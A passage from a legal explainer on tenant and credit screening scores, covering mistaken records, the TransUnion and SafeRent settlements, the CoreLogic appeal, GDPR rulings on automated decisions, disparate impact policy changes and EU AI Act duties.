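| Investigating disputes (2022) | Companies may not put up extra obstacles to disputes | Withdrawn | The duty to investigate, normally within 30 days |
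| Reasons from complex models (2022, 2023) | No exception for algorithms that are hard to explain | Withdrawn | Specific reasons under Regulation B |
| Plainly false data (2022) | Companies should filter out impossible entries, such as a debt older than the debtor | Apparently still active | The same accuracy duty |

Morgan Lewis still listed the guidance on plainly false data as active in April 2026.

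The withdrawals did not repeal any duty in the last column. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a note by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), points out that the CFPB did not dispute the documents' content but withdrew them because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance. NCLC (2025) also explains how lawyers can still use the old interpretations in court. An adviser can use their reasoning but should cite the statute or regulation first and say that the guidance has been withdrawn.

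Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that concern discrimination, not notices. The CFPB's July manual still includes the duty to give a specific reason.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May 2026. The report looks doubtful because its description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, and no copy of a new circular seems to have appeared. The new circular is not safe to cite unless the original can be found.

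Weaker enforcement may matter more than the missing guidance. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Applicants can still sue a screening company themselves over inaccurate reports, but they need a lawyer and time.

### How the wrong record gets into a report

Screening companies have to match applicants with court records, which often lack a Social Security number or even a date of birth. Some companies search loosely to avoid missing anything. The Markup describes a search for Terrence Enright that used the terms "Enright, Ter*" and "Terrence, Enr*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. It returned Teri Enwright's eviction record from another state.

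Loose matching is riskier for people with common names. More than 12 million Latinos in the United States share 26 surnames. Marco Fernandez, who had a top-secret security clearance, sued the screening company RentGrow because his report included information about Mario Fernandez Santana, a man on a federal watch list. According to the lawsuit, the two had different dates of birth and lived in different countries.

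In 2017, after a settlement with 31 state attorneys general, the three big credit bureaus agreed to a stricter standard for matching public records to people. They now match records by name, address and either Social Security number or date of birth. The Markup found no equivalent standard among screening companies.

A record can also mislead when it belongs to the right person, because a court may have dismissed the case or sealed it from public view. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man, could not move into a flat in his mother's building because of a theft charge that had been dismissed. Upturn writes that the screening company's report told the property manager only that "disqualifying records were found", without giving the charge, its date or its outcome.

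Nobody outside the industry knows how many screening reports contain errors. The best figure for eviction records comes from *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021), in which Porton, Gromis and Desmond examined 3.6 million court records from 12 states. On average, 22% were unclear about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. In a 2012 FTC study of credit reports, about one consumer in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to affect the price of a loan. None of these figures is an error rate for screening reports, which may add matching errors to mistakes in the underlying records.

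Lawsuits show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. The Markup collected about 150 relevant cases. The industry's trade association replied that these were not evidence of a systemic problem, but screening companies do not publish the error rates needed to check that claim. They also settle nearly every case, usually on condition that the applicant does not discuss it.

### The action against TransUnion's rental screening business

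The largest federal case about such errors concerned TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, which sells reports to thousands of landlords and other clients. The FTC and the CFPB sued the company and its parent, TransUnion, in October 2023. They alleged that it had no reasonable procedures to prevent several kinds of error:

- Until April 2021 it often listed several stages of one eviction case as separate events, so a tenant with one case could appear to have several.
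- It reported that a landlord had filed a case but not that the court had dismissed it, sometimes years earlier, or reported a judgment for the landlord in a dismissed case.
- It labelled the sum a landlord had claimed as the "Judgment Amount", as if a court had awarded it.
- It included eviction records that courts had sealed.

The agencies also alleged that the company often did not tell applicants which outside firm had supplied a record. An applicant could correct one report and find the same mistake in another, because the supplier still had it.

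The court approved a settlement on 18 October 2023, according to the CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*. The companies had to pay $11 million to consumers and a $4 million penalty. LexBlog reports that they neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Earlier that month, a Georgia court had approved a class action settlement over many of the same problems.

The FTC called the sum the largest it had ever recovered in a tenant screening case, but the other terms may be more useful to applicants. The company must name its suppliers, leave sealed and unresolved cases out of its reports, and give applicants a free copy of everything it might send a landlord. The requirement to share everything goes further than the Act, which allows companies to withhold risk scores. The company must also publish a sample notice that prompts landlords to share the report and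 explain why they refused the applicant. These terms bind only TransUnion and its subsidiary.

The case concerned court records, but online data raises the same matching problem. A search of public posts for "Maria Garcia" has no date of birth to check against, and an account may be a parody or belong to someone else. Asking applicants for their usernames, as Certn does, should prevent many of these mistakes. A company can still draw a wrong conclusion from an applicant's own post, and it might defend a quoted joke as accurate because the applicant did write it.

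Correct documents do not guarantee a correct result. In *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (CalMatters, 2026), Dillon Forst, a former mortgage banker, describes applying for a flat in San Diego County. An employee acknowledged that his income had been miscalculated, but the problem remained unresolved. This is one applicant's account, and it is unclear what the software did, but it shows why an adviser should ask for a new calculation as well as a corrected record.

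### Automated decisions under EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

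In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected scoring companies' argument that none of this applied to them because the lender made the decision (*SCHUFA*, C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret.

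The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. In this case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The Court was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA, which had calculated it, would have had no duty to explain it.

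In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court said she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

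The scoring company also relied on trade secrets, but the Court held that a company cannot simply refuse access on that ground. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also found an Austrian rule incompatible with the GDPR because it normally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

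### A landlord who buys a score

Neither ruling concerned a tenancy, but a lease is a contract, so the same test should apply. If a landlord refuses everyone below a cut-off without looking further, the screening company that calculated the score is making an automated decision and needs one of the three exceptions. Necessity would be hard to prove, since many landlords choose tenants without a score, and consent is a weak basis when applicants who withhold it may lose the flat. A refused applicant could demand an explanation from the screening company, which could not avoid giving one by saying that the landlord made the decision.

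If the landlord reads each application and often departs from the recommendation, the score is probably not a decision under Article 22, though the applicant can still ask both companies for a copy of their personal data. Most cases will be less clear, because the Court did not say how heavily a landlord must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A landlord who sees only the word "reject" would struggle to show that anything else affected the decision. A record of when the landlord departed from the recommendation would be good evidence, but an applicant may need a regulator's help to get it.

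The rulings do not bind UK courts, and Parliament loosened the UK's version of Article 22 in 2025, so renters in England cannot rely on the rulings directly. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the EU article, so an adviser should check the current text.

### A useless explanation and a usable one

In a hypothetical case, a landlord refuses an applicant for a flat that rents for $1,500 a month. The screening company starts the score at 650 and deducts points for anything its model classifies as a risk.

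| | Useless explanation | Usable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "You did not meet our screening criteria." | "We refused you because your score was 570 and we require 600. We chose that cut-off ourselves." |
| Data | "We used third-party records and digital signals." | "The score used an eviction case from March 2023, the $3,500 monthly income in the bank account you connected, and the Android phone you applied from." |
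| Effect | "Our provider's model weighs many factors." | "The eviction case cost you 45 points, rent at 43% of your income cost 25, and the phone cost 10." |
| What would have changed the result | "We cannot discuss individual results." | "Without the eviction case you would have scored 615 and passed. An income of $4,500 alone would have raised your score to 595, and a different phone to 580." |
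| Next step | "Please contact the provider." | "Send us the court's record or proof of other income by Friday. A named member of staff will have the score recalculated, and we will not let the flat before then." |

The useless version could satisfy the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it also included the screening company's details and the standard statement of rights. A lender could not use it, because it gives no specific reason. With the usable version, the applicant knows to check the eviction case first. If the court dismissed the case or it belongs to someone else, correcting the record could get the applicant the flat. If the case is genuine, proof of a second income would bring the score within five points of the required score, which is a good argument for an exception from the landlord.

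A screening company may object that explaining refusals would help applicants game the score. Each explanation reveals only a few of the model's weights, but applicants could pool hundreds of explanations to learn more. Disclosure does little harm to a score that relies on eviction records and salaries, because those are much harder to change than a phone.

The explanation also has to be true. An auditor can test it by re-entering the applicant's data without the eviction case and checking that the score rises to 615.

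If thirty people apply for one flat, passing the cut-off may not be enough. In that case, the landlord should also give the successful applicant's score, without naming them. If that score was 640, the applicant in this example would know that correcting the eviction case, which raises their score to 615, would not have got them this flat but might get them the next one.

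## Proving discrimination by a score in court

A refusal based on a score may be unlawful if the score shuts out too many members of a protected group without a good reason, even if it uses accurate data and the landlord explains it honestly. In the United States, renters can challenge such a score through a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. Two leading cases involve the same screening company under different names, and both concern the use of credit, eviction or criminal records rather than online behaviour.

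### Three steps and a secret formula

*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, sets out a three-step test for proving discrimination. The steps come from a regulation by the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove | Useful evidence about a secret score |
|---|---|---|---|
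| 1 | Applicant | The practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect | Refusal rates by group, with and without the disputed input |
| 2 | Landlord or screening company | The practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest | Tests of the score against real tenancies |
| 3 | Applicant | Another practice could serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect | A less discriminatory alternative, tested on the same applicants |

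An applicant rarely has the evidence for step one when the case begins, because the company holds the refusal rates. The company will usually have to disclose them only if the claim survives a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case before anyone has examined the evidence. When ruling on the motion, the judge assumes the applicant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they make the claim plausible. An applicant can therefore start with public statistics, such as typical credit scores by race, and ask for the company's data and model later.

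The applicant also has to identify a policy, because one employee's mistake is not enough. A formula that scores every applicant is a policy, even if nobody outside the company knows what is in it. But an applicant who objects to one input needs to show what that input does.

In the earlier two-group example, the landlord refused 200 of 1,000 applicants from Group A and 600 of 1,000 from Group B. Suppose the landlord used a score that counts credit card debt, and the applicant's expert obtains the model and scores the same people again without that debt. With the same cut-off, refusals fall to 180 in Group A and 350 in Group B. The gap between the refusal rates shrinks from 40 percentage points to 17, so counting credit card debt added 23 points. If the new version also predicts arrears about as well as the original, the applicant has good evidence for step three too. The expert may first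 have to estimate applicants' race, as Relman Colfax did at Upstart.

A screening company could find step two difficult, because the public evidence that tenancy scores predict arrears is mostly advertising. The company may have better tests in its files, but it would have to produce them.

### The causal link after *Inclusive Communities*

In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, in which a plaintiff need not prove intent to discriminate. In the case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a non-profit had accused the state of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

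The majority relied partly on the Act's wording, which makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one because of race. The phrase "otherwise make unavailable" concerns the result of an action, not the motive. Congress had also amended the Act in 1988 to protect landlords who exclude people convicted of making or distributing drugs. That exemption would have had little purpose if only intentional discrimination were unlawful.

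The Court also limited these claims through a "robust causality requirement". The plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the difference between groups, not just that the difference exists. Otherwise a landlord could be liable for inequalities in wealth or policing that existed before anyone applied for the flat.

Appeal courts disagree about how much this added. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, considers it more demanding than HUD's regulation. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires evidence that the challenged policy, and not some other factor, caused the difference. The Second Circuit does not treat "robust causality" as a new rule, but still requires a direct link between the policy and the harm. Emigrant Mortgage Company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling against the lender, argued that the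 circuits were divided.

A screening company could use the requirement to argue that unequal debts caused the gap and its score merely reflected them. The expert's test in the invented example would be a good reply, because it changes only the formula and keeps everyone's debts the same. A court could still find that the remaining 17 points had another cause.

### Mary Louis's case against SafeRent

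Mary Louis, a Black renter in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for a flat managed by Metropolitan Management Group. Her application was rejected because of her SafeRent score, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights reports that she had to move into a more expensive flat. Louis, a local non-profit and Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, sued SafeRent and Metropolitan in May 2022.

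The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* describes a score from 200 to 800 that relied heavily on credit history and eviction data. The plaintiffs objected that the score used credit history, which included debts unrelated to renting, and ignored housing vouchers. They sued on behalf of two groups of Massachusetts applicants who were denied housing because of their SafeRent scores: all voucher holders, and Black and Hispanic voucher holders.

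Ignoring the voucher makes a large difference to the estimated risk. According to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At 73%, the authority would pay $1,095 of a $1,500 monthly rent and the tenant would pay $405. An old credit card debt is weak evidence that someone will miss a $405 payment, and the landlord would receive most of the rent even if they did.

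The plaintiffs did not have SafeRent's formula, so they used national credit scores to support their claim of racial impact. The median score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers, according to an Urban Institute study. These figures made the claim plausible but would have been weak evidence at trial, because the racial gap among voucher holders in Massachusetts might be smaller than the national gap.

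SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it, in effect because it is not a landlord and does not decide who gets a flat. It also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. According to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023), the federal government filed a statement in January 2023 explaining why the Act covers companies that screen tenants.

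On 26 July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the Fair Housing Act claims against both companies continue. She held that the Act applied to SafeRent and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a disparate impact. According to Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs had alleged that landlords relied solely on the score, which they could not adjust. Kelley dismissed a separate claim against SafeRent under the state's consumer protection law.

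The parties signed a settlement in March 2024, and the court gave final approval on 20 November. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million in cash payments to applicants. The court awarded the other $1.1 million in lawyers' fees and costs, and approved payments of $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas for representing the other applicants.

SafeRent also agreed to change its practices for at least five years. For applicants with vouchers, it may not use its scoring model to recommend that a landlord "approve" or "decline" unless civil rights experts have validated the model as fair. Until then, it may give landlords only background information, without a score. It must train its clients on the limits of its scores. The court can enforce the agreement during those years. The Clearinghouse does not mention a geographical limit, but Cohen Milstein refers to voucher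 holders in Massachusetts, so an adviser in another state would need to check the agreement itself.

The case was settled, so no court decided whether SafeRent's score discriminated, whether it predicted arrears badly or whether a fairer alternative existed. Kelley's 2023 ruling is useful to applicants, but it decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and other courts don't have to follow it.

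### The CoreLogic trial and appeal

SafeRent, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, faced a similar argument in Connecticut, but the court there heard the evidence and ruled for the company.

The case concerned Mikhail Arroyo, the disabled man whom a landlord had refused over a theft charge. In April 2016 his mother, Carmen Arroyo, applied to move with him into a larger flat in her building. WinnResidential, which managed the building, refused him after checking his details with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's search for criminal records. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the charge was still pending and his mother learned a year later that it had been withdrawn, though some accounts say it had already been dismissed when he was refused. In June 2017, ten days after a state hearing on the refusal, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in.

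Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center argued that CoreLogic's CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. After a ten-day trial without a jury, the district court ruled on 20 July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord set the criteria and made the decision. Six days later, Judge Kelley held in Massachusetts that the Act did apply to the same company.

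The Second Circuit decided the appeal on 20 February 2026. It rejected the idea that the Act excludes screening companies, since anyone who makes housing unavailable because of race can be liable. CoreLogic still won because Arroyo had not proved that the company directly caused the refusal. The court held that a company is liable only for harm that happens "at the first step" after its own conduct, and the landlord had made several decisions between CoreLogic's search and the refusal.

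WinnResidential had chosen which types of offence counted, how serious they had to be, how far back to look and which staff could see the full record. It could have accepted Mikhail despite the result. The default message on the report told staff to check that the records applied to the applicant and then follow their own policy.

Arroyo replied that CoreLogic could have left out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The court answered that federal law allows companies to report convictions, and other criminal records less than seven years old. She also objected that the local manager could not see the details behind the result. But CrimSAFE showed them by default, and WinnResidential had turned that setting off because it feared commissions would influence its staff.

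Her last argument was that WinnResidential had merely passed on CoreLogic's judgement. Under the "cat's paw" theory, someone can be liable for a decision that another person formally makes without really thinking about it. The argument had some support, because WinnResidential had told the state agency that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" and trusted CoreLogic's reports. The court was not persuaded, because the landlord had chosen the criteria. That seems right for a search filter, since a landlord that chooses to exclude people with recent theft charges has made a policy even if it never reads an individual charge.

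The court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no right to sue. The non-profit had spent money investigating CrimSAFE and educating people about it, but under a 2024 Supreme Court decision an organisation cannot gain that right by spending money to oppose a practice. At least within the Second Circuit, which covers Connecticut, New York and Vermont, a group that studies a score therefore needs an applicant harmed by the score to bring a case.

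### When a screening company may be liable

The two results can be reconciled because Kelley had to assume that landlords relied solely on a score they could not adjust, while the Connecticut court had evidence that the landlord controlled the filter. If SafeRent had gone to trial, it might have shown that its clients chose their own cut-offs or made exceptions.

Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, a company that chooses the inputs and weights of a score, sets the cut-off and tells the landlord to "decline" looks much more like the direct cause of a refusal. A landlord who follows the recommendation without thinking may merely pass on the company's decision. The case is harder when the company writes the formula and the landlord chooses the cut-off, because both contributed to the result.

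An applicant would do well to sue both the screening company and the landlord, as Louis did. If only the screening company is sued, it can blame the landlord, who is not there to dispute this. The contract and the product's settings would help show which of them made the decision.

Neither case tested online data, but a hidden online input could make the screening company's role easier to prove. WinnResidential knew that it was filtering for criminal records because it had set the filter. A landlord who buys a score that uses device type may not know about that input, and in that case did not choose it. The applicant would still have to prove that device type widened the racial gap, and there is much less published evidence on that than on credit scores.

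### How federal agencies abandoned disparate impact

The government that supported Louis in 2023 has since changed its policy. The table shows the main steps.

| Date | Body | Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | President | Executive Order 14281 told agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as possible | Agencies are carrying it out |
| September 2025 | HUD | Gave priority to intentional discrimination and withdrew guidance on disparate impact | HUD's current policy |
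| December 2025 | Justice Department | Removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money | Final |
| 14 January 2026 | HUD | Proposed removing its Fair Housing Act regulation on disparate impact | Apparently not final |
| 22 April 2026 | CFPB | Removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its equal-credit regulation | In force since 21 July; under challenge |
| 7 August 2026 | FTC | Announced that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims | FTC's current policy |

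HUD (2026) proposed a rule that would delete the three-step test without replacing it. *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell written after the FTC's announcement, described the proposal as still pending. No final rule seems to have appeared since, but an adviser should check before relying on the regulation.

The documents HUD withdrew include a 2016 memorandum on how to prove disparate impact after *Inclusive Communities*, according to NCLC (2026). It is less clear whether HUD also withdrew the guidance most relevant to scores, an April 2024 document on credit, criminal and eviction records in tenant screening. NCLC's *New Guidance Suggests Remedies* notes that this document also discussed machine learning. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*,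 a guide for landlords, says that HUD revoked guidance it considered inconsistent with the Act. An adviser should check whether HUD revoked the 2024 document before citing it.

The CFPB had changed its practice before its rule took effect. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce fair lending law. It looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

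Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two fair lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. They argue that the agency exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and did not follow the required procedure. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director. The consultancies also have a commercial interest, because lenders pay such firms to check for violations of fair lending law.

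The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders are now subject to it. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal.

### The government's reasons and the replies

The CFPB's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact and has no "effects-based language" like that in some other statutes, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Regulation B had allowed disparate impact claims because the Federal Reserve Board, which originally wrote it, relied on the Act's legislative history. State attorneys general replied that the Act, properly read, does authorise such claims, according to Orrick (2025).

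HUD cannot make the same argument about the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court rejected it in 2015. Instead, HUD says that courts should decide how disparate impact liability works, rather than an agency. It also objects that its own rules set out tests that are not in the Act and presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups, according to Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Rule* (2026), which reproduces HUD's summary.

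The objection that HUD's test presumes discrimination is weak, because an applicant must first prove that a policy caused the difference in outcomes between groups, and the landlord can then justify the policy. Arroyo's claim failed at the first step even though the Second Circuit used this test.

The executive order argues more broadly that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. The FTC adds that almost any policy affects groups differently and that judging policies by their effects requires analysing outcomes by race. Companies have reason to be concerned, because a landlord who requires proof of income will probably refuse more people from poorer groups. The usual answer is that the landlord can defend the requirement at step two, but doing so costs money even if the landlord wins.

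Critics reply that a test of intent misses too much discrimination. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's view that disparate impact liability can counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". A score may involve no prejudice at all, because a proxy can disadvantage a group even if nobody at the company thought about race. A rule that forbids only deliberate discrimination would not cover most such scores.

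The attorneys general quoted by Orrick (2026) say that HUD misread the case law, ignored how much people rely on the rule, and had no good reason to shorten the comment period from the usual 60 days to 30. NCLC argues that the proposal responds to the executive order rather than to any change in the law.

The CFPB seems to have a stronger legal position than HUD, since the Supreme Court has never said that the equal-credit law covers disparate impact. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Court's conservative majority may well agree with the agency. HUD's proposal would probably change less, because deleting a regulation cannot overturn *Inclusive Communities*. But Lehman (2026) points out in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would have to work out for themselves who must prove what. Courts already disagree about causation.

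### What an applicant can still use

Renters refused a tenancy can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, whatever HUD chooses to enforce. The Act also covers home loans, so mortgage applicants can use it. Someone refused an ordinary personal loan is in a weaker position because Regulation B no longer provides for such claims. They could argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself allows them, but the court would have to reject the CFPB's reading of that Act.

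Claims of intentional discrimination are unaffected. An applicant could bring one if a landlord refused her because a report like Tenant Assured's showed that she was pregnant. Husch Blackwell notes that courts still allow statistics as evidence of intent or of an unlawful proxy. It advises companies not to dismantle their fair lending programmes, partly because states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

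People may find it harder to get help with a discrimination claim than to find a legal basis for one. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says that private fair housing groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The Alliance says that federal attempts to cut funding forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, and it does not think discrimination fell. The figures exclude complaints to HUD and to the state and local agencies it funds, because HUD refused to share the data.

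State law has therefore become more important. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover housing and lending, according to Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade association of consumer lenders, reports that Illinois has also acted to preserve or strengthen disparate impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. New York reminded lenders that its own fair lending law still applies.

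On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance on discrimination law. The version published by the Massachusetts Attorney General, *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, says that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress, and that the states will enforce laws against both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact. The guidance covers housing and lending as well as employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

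The signatories are California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. This is not a complete list of states with such protection, since it omits New Jersey. The guidance creates no new rights, so a claim has to rest on the state's own statute. It is mainly useful for identifying states where the attorney general may respond to a complaint.

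HUD has tried to limit what state agencies enforce. According to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD’s fair housing policy* (2026), 15 states and the District of Columbia sued in March over HUD guidance that threatened the certification of state and local fair housing agencies. In September, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced in *Washington victorious over HUD’s attack on fair housing protections* that Washington and other states had won relief from conditions HUD had tried to attach to enforcement funding. Washington has received between about $180,000 and $365,000 of this funding a year.

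Some states and cities also protect people by source of income, which usually means that a landlord may not refuse someone because they would pay with a voucher. Massachusetts law includes this protection, although the Fair Housing Act does not, which helps explain why one of the groups in Louis's case included voucher holders of every race. An applicant who brings such a claim can avoid the hardest statistics, because they do not have to show that the score affects one race more than another. They would still need to show that it disadvantages voucher holders, for example by treating them as responsible for the whole rent.

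### Indirect discrimination in the UK and EU

In British and EU law, discrimination by effect is called indirect discrimination. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the landlord or lender can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law uses a similar test, and its Racial Equality Directive covers housing. Preventing arrears is clearly a legitimate aim, so the outcome of a dispute over a score would probably depend on how well the score predicts arrears and whether a less harmful method would do.

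When a formula is secret, claimants in the UK and EU may find it easier to make an initial case than those in the United States. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority candidates had passed a civil service test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but did not have to explain the reason. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Danfoss* (1989), holding that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A refused applicant could argue that the same rule should apply to an opaque score, although they would still need figures for each group.

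## What the law requires before a scoring system is used

Mary Louis's case against SafeRent took two and a half years to settle, and she had to rent somewhere else long before then. A lawsuit can compensate an applicant and improve a score for later applicants, but it begins only after someone has been refused a home because of the score, suspected the reason and found a lawyer.

Other laws impose duties before anyone is scored. The EU AI Act requires vendors to assess a score's risks, document how it works and let a person overrule it. It also requires landlords to notify applicants, and it bans some scores. Colorado and California rely more on notice and human review, and their main rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027.

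### What the EU AI Act requires of credit scores

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. Companies may still sell and use high-risk systems, but the vendor must:

- identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
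- check the training data for errors and for biases that could lead to discrimination
- document how the system works and design it to keep logs
- state its accuracy in the instructions for users
- design it so that a person can understand and override its results
- register it in an EU database.

The organisation that runs the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must tell applicants that the system is in use and assign a trained person to oversee it. Before first using a credit scoring system, the deployer must also assess who could be harmed and how it would handle complaints.

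The duty to state accuracy could be especially useful in renting, where vendors have published little evidence that their scores work. But the Act sets no minimum AUC, and vendors of credit scores assess their own compliance. No outside body approves the product before sale.

None of these duties applies until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so vendors have a reason to launch early.

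### Are tenancy scores high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention tenancy scores, so whether they count as high-risk depends on what "creditworthiness" means. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define it as a person's ability and willingness to meet contractual obligations to pay for services or credit. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a credit agency's score that a third party uses to decide on access to housing.

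On that reading, a score that predicts missed rent is probably high-risk. A score that predicts only property damage is harder to fit into the definition, and so is Snug's match score, which compares an application with the owner's preferences. Tenancy scores may therefore not all be high-risk.

A vendor could not avoid the classification by having a person make the final decision, because the European Commission looks at the system's intended purpose. Splitting the product into a bank data module and a social media module would not help either, since the Commission treats connected parts with a joint purpose as one system.

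Other exceptions are broader. A tool that mainly detects forged payslips is not high-risk under this heading, even if its output later feeds into a credit assessment. A tool that only sets prices is not high-risk either, so a vendor might argue that the rule does not cover software that sets the size of a deposit. A points system written entirely by hand is not AI under the Act, although a model that learns from past tenancies usually would be.

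These guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Regulators are likely to start from the Commission's reading of the law, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

It is also unclear what a landlord would owe an applicant. If a screening company runs the software and sends the landlord a score, the company may be the deployer and the landlord only a recipient. The Act entitles people to an explanation from a deployer that uses a high-risk system to make a decision. Here the deployer does not make the decision, so an applicant might do better to rely on the *SCHUFA* ruling under the GDPR.

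### Has the EU made predictive scoring of renters illegal?

The AI Act's ban on social scoring does not outlaw all predictive analysis of renters, though it could cover some of the products TechEquity describes. TechEquity overstated the ban when it wrote in July 2024 that such analysis "was recently made illegal in the European Union". The ban did not apply until 2 February 2025.

According to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, a score is banned only if it meets all these conditions:

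1. Someone sells or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

A score based on an applicant's income and past rent payments would usually not meet the third condition, because the data come from a related context and a landlord has a legitimate reason to ask whether someone can pay. The Commission treats ordinary credit scoring as lawful when it uses relevant financial data and complies with consumer protection law.

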